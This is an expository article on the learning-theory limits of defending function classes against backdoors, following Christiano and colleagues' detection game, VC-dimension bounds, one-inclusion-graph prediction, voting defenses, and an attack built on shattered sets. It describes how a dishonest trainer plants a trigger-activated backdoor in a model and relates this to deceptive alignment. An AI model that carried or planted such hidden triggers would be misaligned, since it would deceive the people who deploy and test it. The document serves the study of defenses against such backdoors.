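# Statistical and computational limits on defending function classes against backdoors

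## What is a backdoor, and which ideas from learning theory does the question need?

A backdoor is a change to a machine learning model that makes it behave differently on inputs carrying a secret trigger, while leaving its behavior on almost all other inputs the same. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse). A dishonest trainer can build it so that a tiny adjustment to the application, say in the last digits of the amount, always produces a 1, and can then sell the adjustment to people who would otherwise be refused. The classifier will pass when the bank tests it on applications it has kept aside, because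 honest applicants almost never make the adjustment by accident.

Random testing works poorly here. Suppose an application is 100 bits long and the trainer has changed the answer on exactly one of the $2^{100}$ possible strings. A million strings drawn uniformly at random would include the changed one with probability below $10^{-24}$.

The formal question comes from Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, who did the work at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in Berkeley. Christiano and colleagues posted the paper in September 2024 and revised it that November, and it appeared in 2025 in the proceedings of ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science. Earlier theory had mostly tied backdoors to a training dataset, with an attacker who slips corrupted examples into it. Here the attacker may rewrite the function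 in any way at all, provided that the new function belongs to an agreed class and rarely disagrees with the old one. A defender then receives a function and a single input, and must judge whether that input is the trigger. (The attacker has to work with a trigger drawn at random, a handicap without which the defender would have no chance.)

Whether a defender can protect a class of functions depends heavily on how much computing time the defender has. With unlimited time, the defender can win almost always if the attacker changes the function on a small enough share of inputs. How small depends on the VC dimension of the class, a number that measures its richness. A fast defender, meaning one that runs in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length), can protect every class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. But for the class of all reasonably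 small Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates), standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast defender does noticeably better than a coin flip, even against an attacker who changes the function on only one input. With unlimited time, a defender could protect the same circuits against the same attacker.

### Functions, classes and random examples

The inputs are strings of $n$ bits, for a fixed whole number $n$, so there are $2^n$ of them. Each function assigns 0 or 1 to every input. Real models have richer outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post accompanying the paper, treats the restriction to 0 or 1 as reading a model's output one bit at a time, and suggests that it probably makes no fundamental difference. The restriction lets us use the well-developed theory of learning yes/no functions.

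With $n = 10$ there are 1,024 inputs and therefore $2^{1024}$ such functions, and the only general way to write one down is a table with an entry for every input. At $n = 100$ the table would be too large to store. The theory therefore uses a *function class* $\mathcal{F}$, a set of functions that each have a written description. For questions about computing time, Christiano and colleagues assume that the length of the description grows only polynomially with $n$.

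Conjunctions are a simple case. A conjunction outputs 1 exactly when certain bits have certain values. For instance, it might approve when bit 3 is 1 and bit 8 is 0. Each of the $n$ bits can be required to be 1, required to be 0, or left out, so there are $3^n$ conjunctions, and $2n$ bits are enough to describe any one of them. Polynomial-size circuits are much more expressive. They also have polynomial-length descriptions, but they can carry out any computation that fits within the size limit, and the Alignment Research Center's post describes them as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

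The attacker must take both the *original function* $f$ and the *backdoored function* $f^*$ from the same class. The trigger $x^*$ is a single input on which the two disagree. How much they disagree elsewhere depends on which inputs actually turn up, so the setup includes a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs, and the limit on the attacker takes the form

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon.$$

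For the bank, $\mathcal{D}$ would describe the applications that customers submit. A function could satisfy this condition and still give absurd answers on many strings that don't correspond to any plausible applicant.

The last idea needed from learning theory is the example oracle, a source of random labelled examples. Each request draws a fresh input $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$ and returns $(x, f(x))$.

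### Shattering and VC dimension

The *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures the richness of a class by how freely its functions can label a few points, which is less crude than counting the functions. There are $2^{|S|}$ ways to label a set $S$ of inputs with 0s and 1s, and the class *shatters* $S$ if every one of those labellings comes from some function in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

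For example, each $n$-bit string can be read as a whole number. A threshold function outputs 1 on every number from some cut-off $a$ upwards and 0 on every number below it. Thresholds shatter any single point $c$, because a cut-off at $c$ labels it 1 and a cut-off just above $c$ labels it 0. For two points $c_1 < c_2$, thresholds can produce the labellings (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), but not (1,0), because any cut-off low enough to include $c_1$ also includes $c_2$. Thresholds therefore shatter no pair of points, so their VC dimension is 1, even though there are more than $2^n$ of them.

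Intervals have a slightly higher VC dimension, 2. An interval function outputs 1 between two end points and 0 outside them. Intervals shatter the points 3 and 5 because an interval can cover both points, only the 3, only the 5, or neither. They cannot shatter any three points. The labelling (1,0,1), with the points in order, is impossible because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

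Shattering helps a backdoor attacker because, whatever labels the original function assigns to a shattered set, the class contains another function that flips one chosen label and keeps all the others. With thresholds, by contrast, an attacker who wants to flip the label of a point far from the cut-off has to move the cut-off past it, which also flips the label of every input in between.

The VC dimension of a class is at most the description length of its functions. To shatter $d$ points, a class needs at least $2^d$ different functions, and $R$-bit descriptions can specify at most $2^R$, so $d \leq R$. Polynomial-size circuits have descriptions of polynomial length, so their VC dimension is also polynomial in $n$. The difficulty with them must therefore come from something other than a large VC dimension.

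### Learning from few examples, and the time it takes

The standard model of learning goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and bears the name *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. A learning algorithm draws labelled examples of a function $f$ that it does not know, except that $f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$. It also receives two numbers, an error parameter $\tilde\varepsilon$ and a confidence parameter $\tilde\delta$ (the tildes keep them apart from the attacker's $\varepsilon$ and the defender's chance of losing, $\delta$). It has to output a hypothesis $h$ such that, with probability at least $1 - \tilde\delta$,

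$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[h(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \tilde\varepsilon.$$

The algorithm must do this for every $f$ in the class and every distribution $\mathcal{D}$. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains why the guarantee must be both approximate and probabilistic. Very rare inputs may never appear among the examples, so the hypothesis can only be approximately right, and an unlucky draw of examples can mislead any algorithm, so even approximate correctness can only be probable.

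How many examples does this take? For a finite class there is a short argument. Draw $m$ examples and search the class for any function that agrees with all of them. A bad function, one with error above $\tilde\varepsilon$, survives a single random example with probability below $1 - \tilde\varepsilon$, and survives all $m$ with probability below $(1-\tilde\varepsilon)^m \leq e^{-\tilde\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|\mathcal{F}|$ bad functions, so the chance that even one of them survives is at most $|\mathcal{F}|e^{-\tilde\varepsilon m}$, and this drops to $\tilde\delta$ once

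$$m \geq \frac{1}{\tilde\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln\frac{1}{\tilde\delta}\right).$$

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the size of the class. If each function has a 1,000-bit description and both parameters are 1%, about 70,000 examples are enough. A sharper theorem replaces the logarithm with the VC dimension, which, as Servedio notes, determines the number of examples needed up to constant factors. Thresholds have a small VC dimension, so they are easy to learn even though there are many of them.

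However, searching through $2^{1000}$ descriptions one by one is infeasible, and more data would not help.

Computer scientists draw the line between feasible and infeasible at polynomial time. An algorithm runs in time polynomial in $n$ if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, up to a constant factor. At $n = 100$, a machine that does a billion steps a second takes a thousandth of a second for $n^3$ steps and about 40 trillion years for $2^n$ steps. The line is rough, since an algorithm that takes $n^{50}$ steps counts as polynomial but is useless in practice. However, it doesn't depend on the make of the computer, and a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another generally still runs in polynomial time.

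A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* if some algorithm meets the PAC requirement in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\tilde\varepsilon$ and $1/\tilde\delta$, and its hypothesis can also be evaluated in polynomial time. Without the second condition, an algorithm could output the raw examples as its "hypothesis" and postpone the whole search until prediction time.

Some classes have enough structure to make the long search unnecessary. For conjunctions, the learner starts with every possible condition on every bit, $2n$ in all, and looks only at the examples with label 1. It deletes every condition that one of these examples violates. With four bits, the example 1100 eliminates "bit 1 must be 0", "bit 2 must be 0", "bit 3 must be 1" and "bit 4 must be 1". The remaining conditions form a conjunction that agrees with all the data, and finding it takes a single pass through the examples.

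There is good reason to think that no such shortcut exists for polynomial-size circuits. The evidence comes from *pseudorandom functions* in cryptography. These are families of easily computed functions, each picked out by a secret key of $n$ bits. No polynomial-time test can tell a function with a random key from a completely random function, even if the test can ask for values at inputs of its choice. A fast learner for circuits would produce an accurate hypothesis for a pseudorandom function, but for a truly random function it would be right only about half the time on unseen inputs, because there is nothing to learn. Checking the hypothesis on a few fresh examples would therefore distinguish the two, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandom functions.

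A test "cannot tell apart" two possibilities if its advantage over random guessing is negligible. The advantage is the test's probability of answering correctly minus $1/2$. It is *negligible* if, for every constant $c$, it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ as $n$ grows, so $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $1/n^3$ is not. Noticing an advantage of $\gamma$ takes roughly $1/\gamma^2$ trials, so polynomially many trials are too few to notice a negligible advantage. A defender's advantage is measured the same way, because a defender also has to choose between two possibilities.

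These hardness results are conditional. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Some assumption is currently unavoidable because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find a circuit consistent with any set of examples, and polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable.

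### Judging a model or judging an input

There are two ways to look for a backdoor. *Static detection* means checking whether someone has planted a backdoor in a model, given only the model. *Runtime detection* means checking whether a particular input triggers the backdoor, given the model and that input. In the bank's case, static detection is an inspection on the day the classifier arrives, and runtime detection is a check on each application as it comes in. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the paper, presents the focus on runtime detection as the main departure from earlier work, which had usually studied static detection.

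Christiano and colleagues chose the runtime version partly because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that static detection can be infeasible. Having an input also helps the defender, who only has to recognise the trigger instead of finding it among $2^n$ candidates. If the attacker can alter the model only once, a runtime check is as good as letting the defender alter the model afterwards, because the defender can attach the check to the model and use the two as one. A runtime check would be enough for a bank that only wants to avoid paying out on doctored applications, but it would not help a bank that wants to know, before signing the contract, whether its supplier is honest.

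The defender in this setting also has *white-box* access, meaning it is given the function's complete description, such as a circuit diagram or a list of neural network weights. A black-box defender could only submit inputs and see the outputs. A white-box defender can also trace, step by step, how the function computes its output on the suspicious input.

Unlike a learner, who does not know the function but can trust the examples, the defender knows everything about the function it is given but cannot trust examples computed from it, because an attacker may have altered the function. The defender does not have the original function, but to detect a trigger it would need only one bit of it, the value $f(x)$ at the input in question. If that value differed from the output of the given function, the input would be a trigger.

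## What are the rules of the detection game, and why must the trigger be random?

How well a defender can work out the original function's value at the suspicious input depends on what the attacker may do and on who chooses what first. Definition 3.1 of Christiano and colleagues fixes both with a game. Before play starts, the defender commits to a *detection strategy*, an algorithm that may flip coins. Then:

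1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker looks at $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender sees. On heads, it sees $f$ and a fresh random input $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$. On tails, it sees $f^*$ and $x^*$. It must accept (an ordinary input) or reject (a trigger).

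In the bank's case, the dishonest trainer first chooses an honest classifier. Then a customer picked at random asks for the opposite decision, and the trainer must build a second classifier that grants this request but makes the same decisions as the first for nearly everyone else.

The function $f^*$ is *ε-valid* if

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

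On heads, the defender wins if it accepts. On tails, it wins if it rejects or if $f^*$ is not ε-valid. So an attacker who cannot find an ε-valid $f^*$ for the trigger it has drawn loses on tails.

This often happens with threshold functions, which output 1 from some cut-off upwards. With $n = 10$, the inputs are the numbers 0 to 1,023. If $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform, the cut-off is 512 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the attacker may change the output on at most 10 inputs. If the trigger is 700, the cut-off has to move to 701 or higher, which changes the output on at least 189 inputs. The attacker can stay within the limit only if the trigger is one of the 20 numbers from 502 to 521. A defender that accepts everything therefore loses only if the coin lands tails and the trigger is one of those 20, which happens about 1% of the time.

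An attacker who can only corrupt training examples cannot choose $f^*$ directly, because the training procedure determines it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if information about the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can relearn the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

### What each side knows

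Write $f'$ and $x'$ for the function and input that the defender sees, since it doesn't know which way the coin fell. It receives:

- the full description of $f'$,
- the input $x'$ and the output $f'(x')$,
- the numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$,
- access to the example oracle for $f'$, which returns random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ with their labels.

The defender also knows the class $\mathcal{F}$, because its strategy is built for that class. It gets no description of $\mathcal{D}$, so the oracle is its only way to find out which inputs are common. The defender can usually work out the labels itself from the description of $f'$. The oracle's labels come from $f'$, so if the coin lands tails, they come from the backdoored function.

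The attacker, for its part, knows the detection strategy (though not how the strategy's coin flips will come out). A list of known triggers is no use as a defence, because the defender would have to write the list before chance draws the trigger. The order of play is easiest to see with the quantifiers written out. The class $\mathcal{F}$ is *ε-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$* if

$$\exists A \;\; \forall \mathcal{D} \;\; \forall f \in \mathcal{F}: \quad \mathbb{E}_{x^* \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\min_{f^* \in \mathcal{F}} W_A(\mathcal{D}, f, x^*, f^*)\right] \geq 1 - \delta,$$

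where $A$ is a detection strategy and $W_A$ is its probability of winning once the other choices are fixed. One strategy has to cope with every distribution and every original function. The minimum sits inside the average over $x^*$, so $f^*$ can depend on the trigger. The choice of $f$ sits outside the average, so $f$ cannot.

In this formula, "the attacker" is shorthand for "for all" and "min", not a specific algorithm, so it always finds the best $f^*$, however long the search would take. The attacker also chooses $\mathcal{D}$ and $f$. The Alignment Research Center describes both choices as worst-case assumptions, and it lets the attacker choose $f$ because there may be little that can safely be assumed about the original model.

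### What ε and δ control

The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the attacker, and $\delta$ is the maximum probability with which the defender may lose. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time, so a guarantee is meaningful only if $\delta$ is below $1/2$.

Since heads and tails are equally likely, $\delta$ caps the average of the false-alarm rate on ordinary inputs and the miss rate on triggers. A strategy with $\delta = 1\%$ could have a 2% false-alarm rate and miss no triggers. The even odds are a scoring convention, and triggers may be much rarer in practice. If one loan application in 10,000 were doctored, a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 200 honest applications for every doctored one.

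A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the defender because it restricts the attacker, whereas in PAC learning a smaller error parameter makes the learner's job harder. Any $f^*$ that is valid at $\varepsilon = 1/1000$ is also valid at $\varepsilon = 1/100$, so a defender's strategy that is good enough for the larger value also works for the smaller one. In the threshold example, this reduction in $\varepsilon$ cuts the number of usable triggers from 20 to 2. Below $1/1024$, the attacker cannot change any input, so a defender that always accepts wins every game.

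Christiano and colleagues also suggest a version for functions with real-valued outputs, in which $f^*$ is valid if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[(f^*(x) - f(x))^2\right] \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad |f^*(x^*) - f(x^*)| \geq 1.$$

If the outputs are 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 where the functions disagree and 0 elsewhere, so this definition matches the original. With other outputs, the attacker has more ways to stay within the limit. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it could change the output by 1 on 1% of inputs, or by 10 on one input in 10,000. It could also shift every output by 0.1, but that alone would be too small a change to count at the trigger. The paper makes this suggestion only in a remark, and its theorems are about 0/1 functions.

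### If the attacker could choose the trigger

If the attacker could also choose $x^*$, it would look for two functions in the class that agree on almost all inputs and use an input where they disagree as the trigger.

ε-validity is symmetric. If $f^*$ is a valid backdoored version of $f$ at $x^*$, then $f$ is a valid backdoored version of $f^*$ at the same input, and the attacker could have swapped their roles. Suppose the defender is looking at a function $g$ and an input $z$, and the class contains a function $h$ that is very close to $g$ but disagrees with it at $z$. The defender can't tell from the functions alone whether $g$ is the original and $z$ is an ordinary input, or whether the attacker replaced $h$ with $g$ to change the answer at $z$.

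In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) determined exactly how much damage this ambiguity does in a related problem. In that problem, an attacker who knows the test input in advance corrupts up to a share $\eta$ of the training examples, and the learner should commit to a label only if it can guarantee that the label is correct.

Suppose two functions disagree at the test input and on at most $2\eta$ of the training inputs. The attacker starts from data labelled by one function and gives half of the examples on which they disagree the other function's label. The result is within $\eta$ of the clean data for either function, so the learner cannot tell which function is the true one. Any label it guarantees at the test input would be wrong for one of them.

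Balcan and colleagues also prove the converse, that the learner can guarantee the label if all the functions within $2\eta$ of the true one agree at the test input. So the attack works exactly where nearby functions disagree, and that region can be small. For example, if classifiers divide a nine-dimensional ball with a flat boundary, inputs are spread uniformly over the ball, and 1% of the training data is corrupted, then more than 80% of inputs are safe when the training set is large enough.

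By the same reasoning, the defender in the detection game can reject $x'$ whenever some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of $f'$ and gives $x'$ the other label. This rule catches every valid trigger, even one the attacker chose, because the original function meets both conditions. It also raises false alarms, but few for thresholds. In the example above, the rule rejects the ten inputs on each side of the cut-off, which raises a false alarm on about 2% of ordinary inputs, and the defender loses about 1% of games overall. So letting the attacker choose the trigger does not defeat the defender for every class, and the Alignment Research Center's post accordingly says only that defence would "in general" be impossible.

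For many other classes, though, there is a nearby function that disagrees at *every* input, and the rule ends up rejecting everything.

### Why the original function must come first

A random draw is a simple way to break the symmetry, but it matters where in the game the draw happens.

The attacker has to see the trigger $x^*$ before it chooses $f^*$. If $x^*$ were drawn at random after the attacker had fixed both functions, the functions would differ at $x^*$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, because they differ on at most an $\varepsilon$ share of inputs. A defender that always accepted would then almost always win.

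Letting the attacker also see $x^*$ before choosing $f$ gives it too much of an advantage. Christiano and colleagues show this with the class of functions $\mathbb{1}_a$, each of which outputs 1 at a single input $a$ and 0 everywhere else. With $n = 10$ there are 1,024 of these functions. The class has VC dimension 1, because no function in it can label two inputs (1,1). Let $\mathcal{D}$ be uniform. Any two of the functions differ on exactly two inputs, so setting $\varepsilon = 2/1024$, about 0.2%, allows a switch between any two of them.

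If the trigger $x^*$ were drawn before the attacker chose either function, the attacker could take $f = \mathbb{1}_{x^*}$, whose single 1 is at the trigger, and $f^* = \mathbb{1}_b$ for a random input $b$. (If $b$ equaled $x^*$, the attacker would pick a different single-point function as $f$.) The defender would see $f$ and a fresh random input on heads, and $f^*$ and $x^*$ on tails. Either way, it would see a function whose single 1 is at a random place, together with an unrelated random input. The two cases have exactly the same probability distribution, so every detection strategy would win exactly half the time, even with unlimited computing time.

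Here the attacker has removed a backdoor that was already in $f$. The original function behaves oddly at $x^*$, whereas $f^*$ looks ordinary there.

An attacker who may choose the trigger can do the same thing by drawing $x^*$ at random. The problem also affects larger classes. An interval can contain a single number, and a conjunction can fix all $n$ bits, so both classes include every single-point function, as do polynomial-size circuits. By choosing the trigger, the attacker could use only the single-point functions in any of these classes and reduce the defender to guessing. Conjunctions would then be impossible to defend, even though they are among the easiest classes to learn.

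In the correct order, the attacker must commit to some $f = \mathbb{1}_a$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random. With probability $1023/1024$ the trigger is not $a$, so $f(x^*) = 0$ and the attacker needs a function that equals 1 at $x^*$. The only one in the class is $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$. The defender can then recognize the trigger because its output is 1, which is very rare for an ordinary input.

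So the defender can reject if the output is 1 and accept otherwise. On heads, it makes a mistake only if the random input is $a$, which has probability $1/1024$. On tails, it makes a mistake only if the trigger is $a$, which also has probability $1/1024$. The attacker can then move the 1 to another input, so the output at the trigger becomes 0 and the defender wrongly accepts. The defender therefore wins about 99.9% of games, even though the class and $\varepsilon$ are the same as when it could only guess.

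This rule relies on $\mathcal{D}$ being uniform, but the definition requires a strategy that works for every distribution. If an attacker put half of the probability on $a$, the output would be 1 on half of all ordinary inputs, and the defender would raise a false alarm each time. To avoid these false alarms, the defender can draw samples from the oracle and reject only if the output is 1 *and* $x'$ makes up no more than about an $\varepsilon$ share of the samples. A valid $f^*$ cannot change the answer on an input more common than that, so the extra condition doesn't let any trigger through. With enough samples, the defender's chance of losing is at most roughly $\varepsilon$, whatever distribution the attacker picks.

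## When can a defender with unlimited computing time win?

The rule that protects single-point functions loses about an ε share of games, but it works only for that class. A defender with unlimited computing time has a strategy that works for every class. It loses at most a constant times $d\varepsilon$ of the time, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and apart from constants no strategy can do better. Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues gives the highest confidence with which an unlimited defender can protect a class as

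$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right) \quad \text{as } d \to \infty.$$

Here $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ stands for a quantity that lies between two fixed multiples of $d\varepsilon$, and the $\tfrac12$ is there because a defender can always guess. The proof supplies the multiples. For $d \geq 1$,

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, 1 - 15d\varepsilon\right) \;\leq\; \text{best confidence} \;\leq\; \max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\, 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon\right).$$

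So the defender's confidence tends to 1 exactly when $d\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows, which is written $\varepsilon = o(1/d)$. Suppose $d = n^2$. If the attacker is limited to $\varepsilon = 1/n^3$, the defender wins almost every game once $n$ is large. But if the limit is $\varepsilon = 1/(1000n^2)$, the defender loses between 0.05% and 1.5% of games, however large $n$ gets.

### Predicting one label

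The defender needs to know $f(x')$, the original function's value at the suspicious input. To guess it, the defender can use a *prediction strategy*, which takes some random labelled examples and one new input and guesses the function's value at that input. Unlike a PAC learner, it doesn't have to output a hypothesis that covers all inputs.

*Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1988) describes a prediction strategy that works for any class. Given $m-1$ examples, its prediction is wrong with probability at most $d/m$, whatever the distribution and whichever function in the class produced the labels.

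The strategy combines the $m-1$ example inputs with the new input and lists every way the class can label these $m$ points, at first ignoring the examples' labels. These labellings are the nodes of the *one-inclusion graph*, in which an edge joins two labellings if they differ on exactly one point. If only one labelling in the list fits the examples' labels, it determines the label of the new input. Otherwise two labellings fit. They differ only at the new input, so an edge joins them, and the strategy has to choose one end of that edge.

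*PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (Dughmi, 2025) represents a prediction strategy as an arrow on every edge, pointing at the labelling the strategy will pick. If the true labelling is $y$, the strategy makes a mistake whenever the hidden label belongs to an edge whose arrow points away from $y$. All $m$ points are independent draws from the same distribution, so the new input is equally likely to be any of them. The probability of a mistake is therefore the number of arrows leaving $y$, divided by $m$.

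For example, threshold functions on three points, in increasing order, can produce the labellings 000, 001, 011 and 111, and the graph is a path through these four. If every arrow points towards the labelling with more 1s, the strategy guesses 1 whenever both labels are possible. At most one arrow then leaves each node, so the strategy errs with probability at most 1/3. The same argument works for $m$ points and gives a bound of $1/m$.

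For a general class, the strategy needs an arrangement in which at most $d$ arrows leave any node. The only possible obstacle is a group of nodes with more than $d$ edges per node among themselves, since more than $d$ arrows would then have to leave at least one of them. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) recalls the graph theory behind the converse, that the highest number of edges per node in any group determines the smallest limit on outgoing arrows that an arrangement can meet. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches the remaining step, that no group of nodes in a one-inclusion graph has more than $d$ edges per node.

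A careless choice of arrows can lead to a very high error. Dughmi's example is the class of axis-aligned rectangles, which label points inside the rectangle 1 and points outside it 0. On some arrangements of points, a learner that picks an arbitrary rectangle consistent with the visible labels can get the hidden label wrong every time. A learner that always picks the smallest consistent rectangle makes a mistake only if the hidden point is needed to fix the sides of the smallest rectangle around all the points labelled 1. In the plane, four points are enough to fix the sides, so the error is at most $4/m$, where 4 is the VC dimension of the class.

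The bound $d/m$ is also optimal up to a factor that tends to 1, as *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves. The strategy is powerful partly because it does not have to commit to one function. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) points out that the strategy's guesses at different inputs need not all come from the same function in the class, whereas a learner that searches for the best-fitting function must take all its guesses from that one function.

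The theorem applies only to defenders with unlimited computing time because the strategy must choose the direction of every edge in the graph before it uses any labels, and the graph can have on the order of $m^d$ nodes. For $d = 10$ and $m = 201$, the standard bound on the number of labellings is about $2.5 \times 10^{16}$. If $d$ grows with $n$, as it does for most interesting classes, the running time is exponential.

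### Voting on small samples

The defender draws examples from the oracle, predicts the label of $x'$, and rejects if the prediction differs from $f'(x')$. It wins if its prediction equals $f(x')$.

On tails, the examples are labeled by $f^*$ rather than $f$. This does no harm if the two functions agree on every input in the sample, because an oracle for $f$ would have returned the same examples. But they disagree on each input with probability up to ε, so the sample contains an input where they disagree with probability up to $(m-1)\varepsilon$. A larger sample makes the prediction more accurate but is also more likely to contain such an input.

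A defender that makes just one prediction loses with probability at most $d/m$ on heads and at most $d/m + (m-1)\varepsilon$ on tails. The best choice of $m$ is about $\sqrt{2d/\varepsilon}$, which makes the overall chance of losing about $\sqrt{2d\varepsilon}$. This tends to 0 whenever $d\varepsilon$ does, so a single prediction is enough to show that confidence tends to 1 when $\varepsilon = o(1/d)$. It is not enough to prove the rate in the theorem, because $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is much larger than $d\varepsilon$ when $d\varepsilon$ is small.

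Voting closes this gap. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, had used it against attackers who corrupt training data, and Christiano and colleagues adapted their proof. The defender fixes $m$ as the whole number with

$$\frac{1}{5\varepsilon} < m \leq \frac{1}{5\varepsilon} + 1,$$

which keeps the chance of a spoiled sample at or below 1/5. It then makes $r$ predictions for the same input, each from a fresh sample, and rejects if more than half of them differ from $f'(x')$.

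On heads, no samples are spoiled, so a vote is wrong only if the prediction strategy itself errs. On average, at most a fraction $d/m$ of the votes are wrong. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average $a$ reaches $t$ with probability at most $a/t$. So more than half of the votes are wrong with probability at most $2d/m$.

On tails, a vote can be wrong because its sample is spoiled or because it is an honest mistake, meaning the prediction would have been wrong even with the original function's labels. If half of the votes are wrong, then at least a quarter of all votes have spoiled samples or at least a quarter are honest mistakes. The proof bounds the probabilities of these two events by different methods.

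Once the attacker has chosen $f^*$, the samples are spoiled independently of one another. By Hoeffding's inequality, if each of $r$ independent events has probability at most $p$, the probability that at least a fraction $p + t$ of them occur is at most $e^{-2t^2r}$. With $p = 1/5$ and $p + t = 1/4$, this bound is $e^{-r/200}$, which the defender can make as small as it likes by casting more votes.

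Honest mistakes are not independent, because every vote is about the same input. For example, if the class is the thresholds and the trigger lies right next to the cut-off, nearly every sample will leave a gap around the trigger, and a strategy that guesses 1 when in doubt will make the same mistake each time. More votes don't help with such an input, so the defender can only rely on the trigger rarely being one. Averaged over the random trigger, the expected share of honest mistakes is at most $d/m$, so by Markov's inequality the chance that they reach a quarter of the votes is at most $4d/m$. This step requires a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose it would pick an input on which the votes tend to be wrong.

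The prediction strategy's guarantee holds only on average over both samples and inputs. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) proved in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* that the strategy doesn't always have an equally good guarantee that holds with high probability. The average guarantee is enough for the defence, which relies on Markov's inequality.

Heads and tails are equally likely, so the defender's overall chance of losing is at most

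$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2d}{m} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4d}{m} + e^{-r/200}\right) = \frac{3d}{m} + \frac{1}{2}e^{-r/200}.$$

Since $m > 1/(5\varepsilon)$, the first term is strictly below $15d\varepsilon$, and with enough votes the whole sum is also below it. The constant 15 comes from using round numbers, and choosing them more carefully in the same argument lowers it to about 12.

For $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the rule gives $m = 201$, so each vote uses 200 examples. The bound on the defender's probability of losing is $30/201$, or about 0.149, plus the Hoeffding term. With 2,000 votes, that term is about 0.00002, so the defender uses 400,000 examples and wins with probability at least about 0.85.

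At these numbers, voting doesn't improve the guarantee. By the calculation for one prediction above, a single prediction from 140 examples has a guarantee of about 0.86. Voting helps when ε is smaller. At $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, the bound on the chance of losing is about 1.4% for a single prediction and 0.15% for the vote.

The defender also has to know ε, because the sample size depends on it. If the attacker had actually changed the output on 0.4% of inputs instead of 0.1%, about 55% of the 200-example samples would contain a changed input, and the proof would not guarantee any protection.

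Christiano and colleagues describe the defence as a kind of regularization. When ε is small compared with $1/d$, the attacker has to pick a "strange" function, meaning that a learner given random examples from it usually produces a function that behaves more normally at the trigger. Averaging over functions close to the given one works almost as well as relearning from examples.

### An attack on a shattered set

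The upper limit on the defender's confidence comes from an attacker who uses a set of inputs that the class shatters. One example is the class of parity functions on ten bits. Each function has a ten-bit key $a$ and outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in the positions where $a$ has a 1. If an input has a single 1, in position $i$, the output is the $i$-th bit of the key. Any labelling of the ten inputs with a single 1 therefore gives the bits of a key, so the class shatters them. There are only $2^{10}$ keys, too few to shatter a larger set, so $d = 10$.

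With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the attacker chooses a distribution that produces only these ten inputs. Nine are rare, with probability 0.001 each, and the tenth has probability 0.991. The attacker picks a random key whose last bit is 0. If the trigger is one of the nine rare inputs, the attacker flips the matching bit of the key. The new function disagrees with the original on half of all 1,024 inputs, but only one of those can occur under the chosen distribution, so $f^*$ is valid. If the trigger is the common input, the attacker has no valid move and forfeits the game if the coin lands tails.

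When the coin lands heads, a rare input comes with a random key. When it lands tails, the attacker has flipped one bit of the key, but the result is still a random key. The defender therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited computing time. It always wins on the common input by accepting, and wins half the time on a rare one. Rare inputs turn up in 0.9% of games, so its confidence is at most $1 - 0.009/2 = 0.9955$.

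The definition has the attacker choose a particular $f$ rather than a random one. This makes no difference, because if the defender wins 99.55% of games on average over the keys, it wins at most 99.55% for some key, and the attacker can choose the $f$ with that key.

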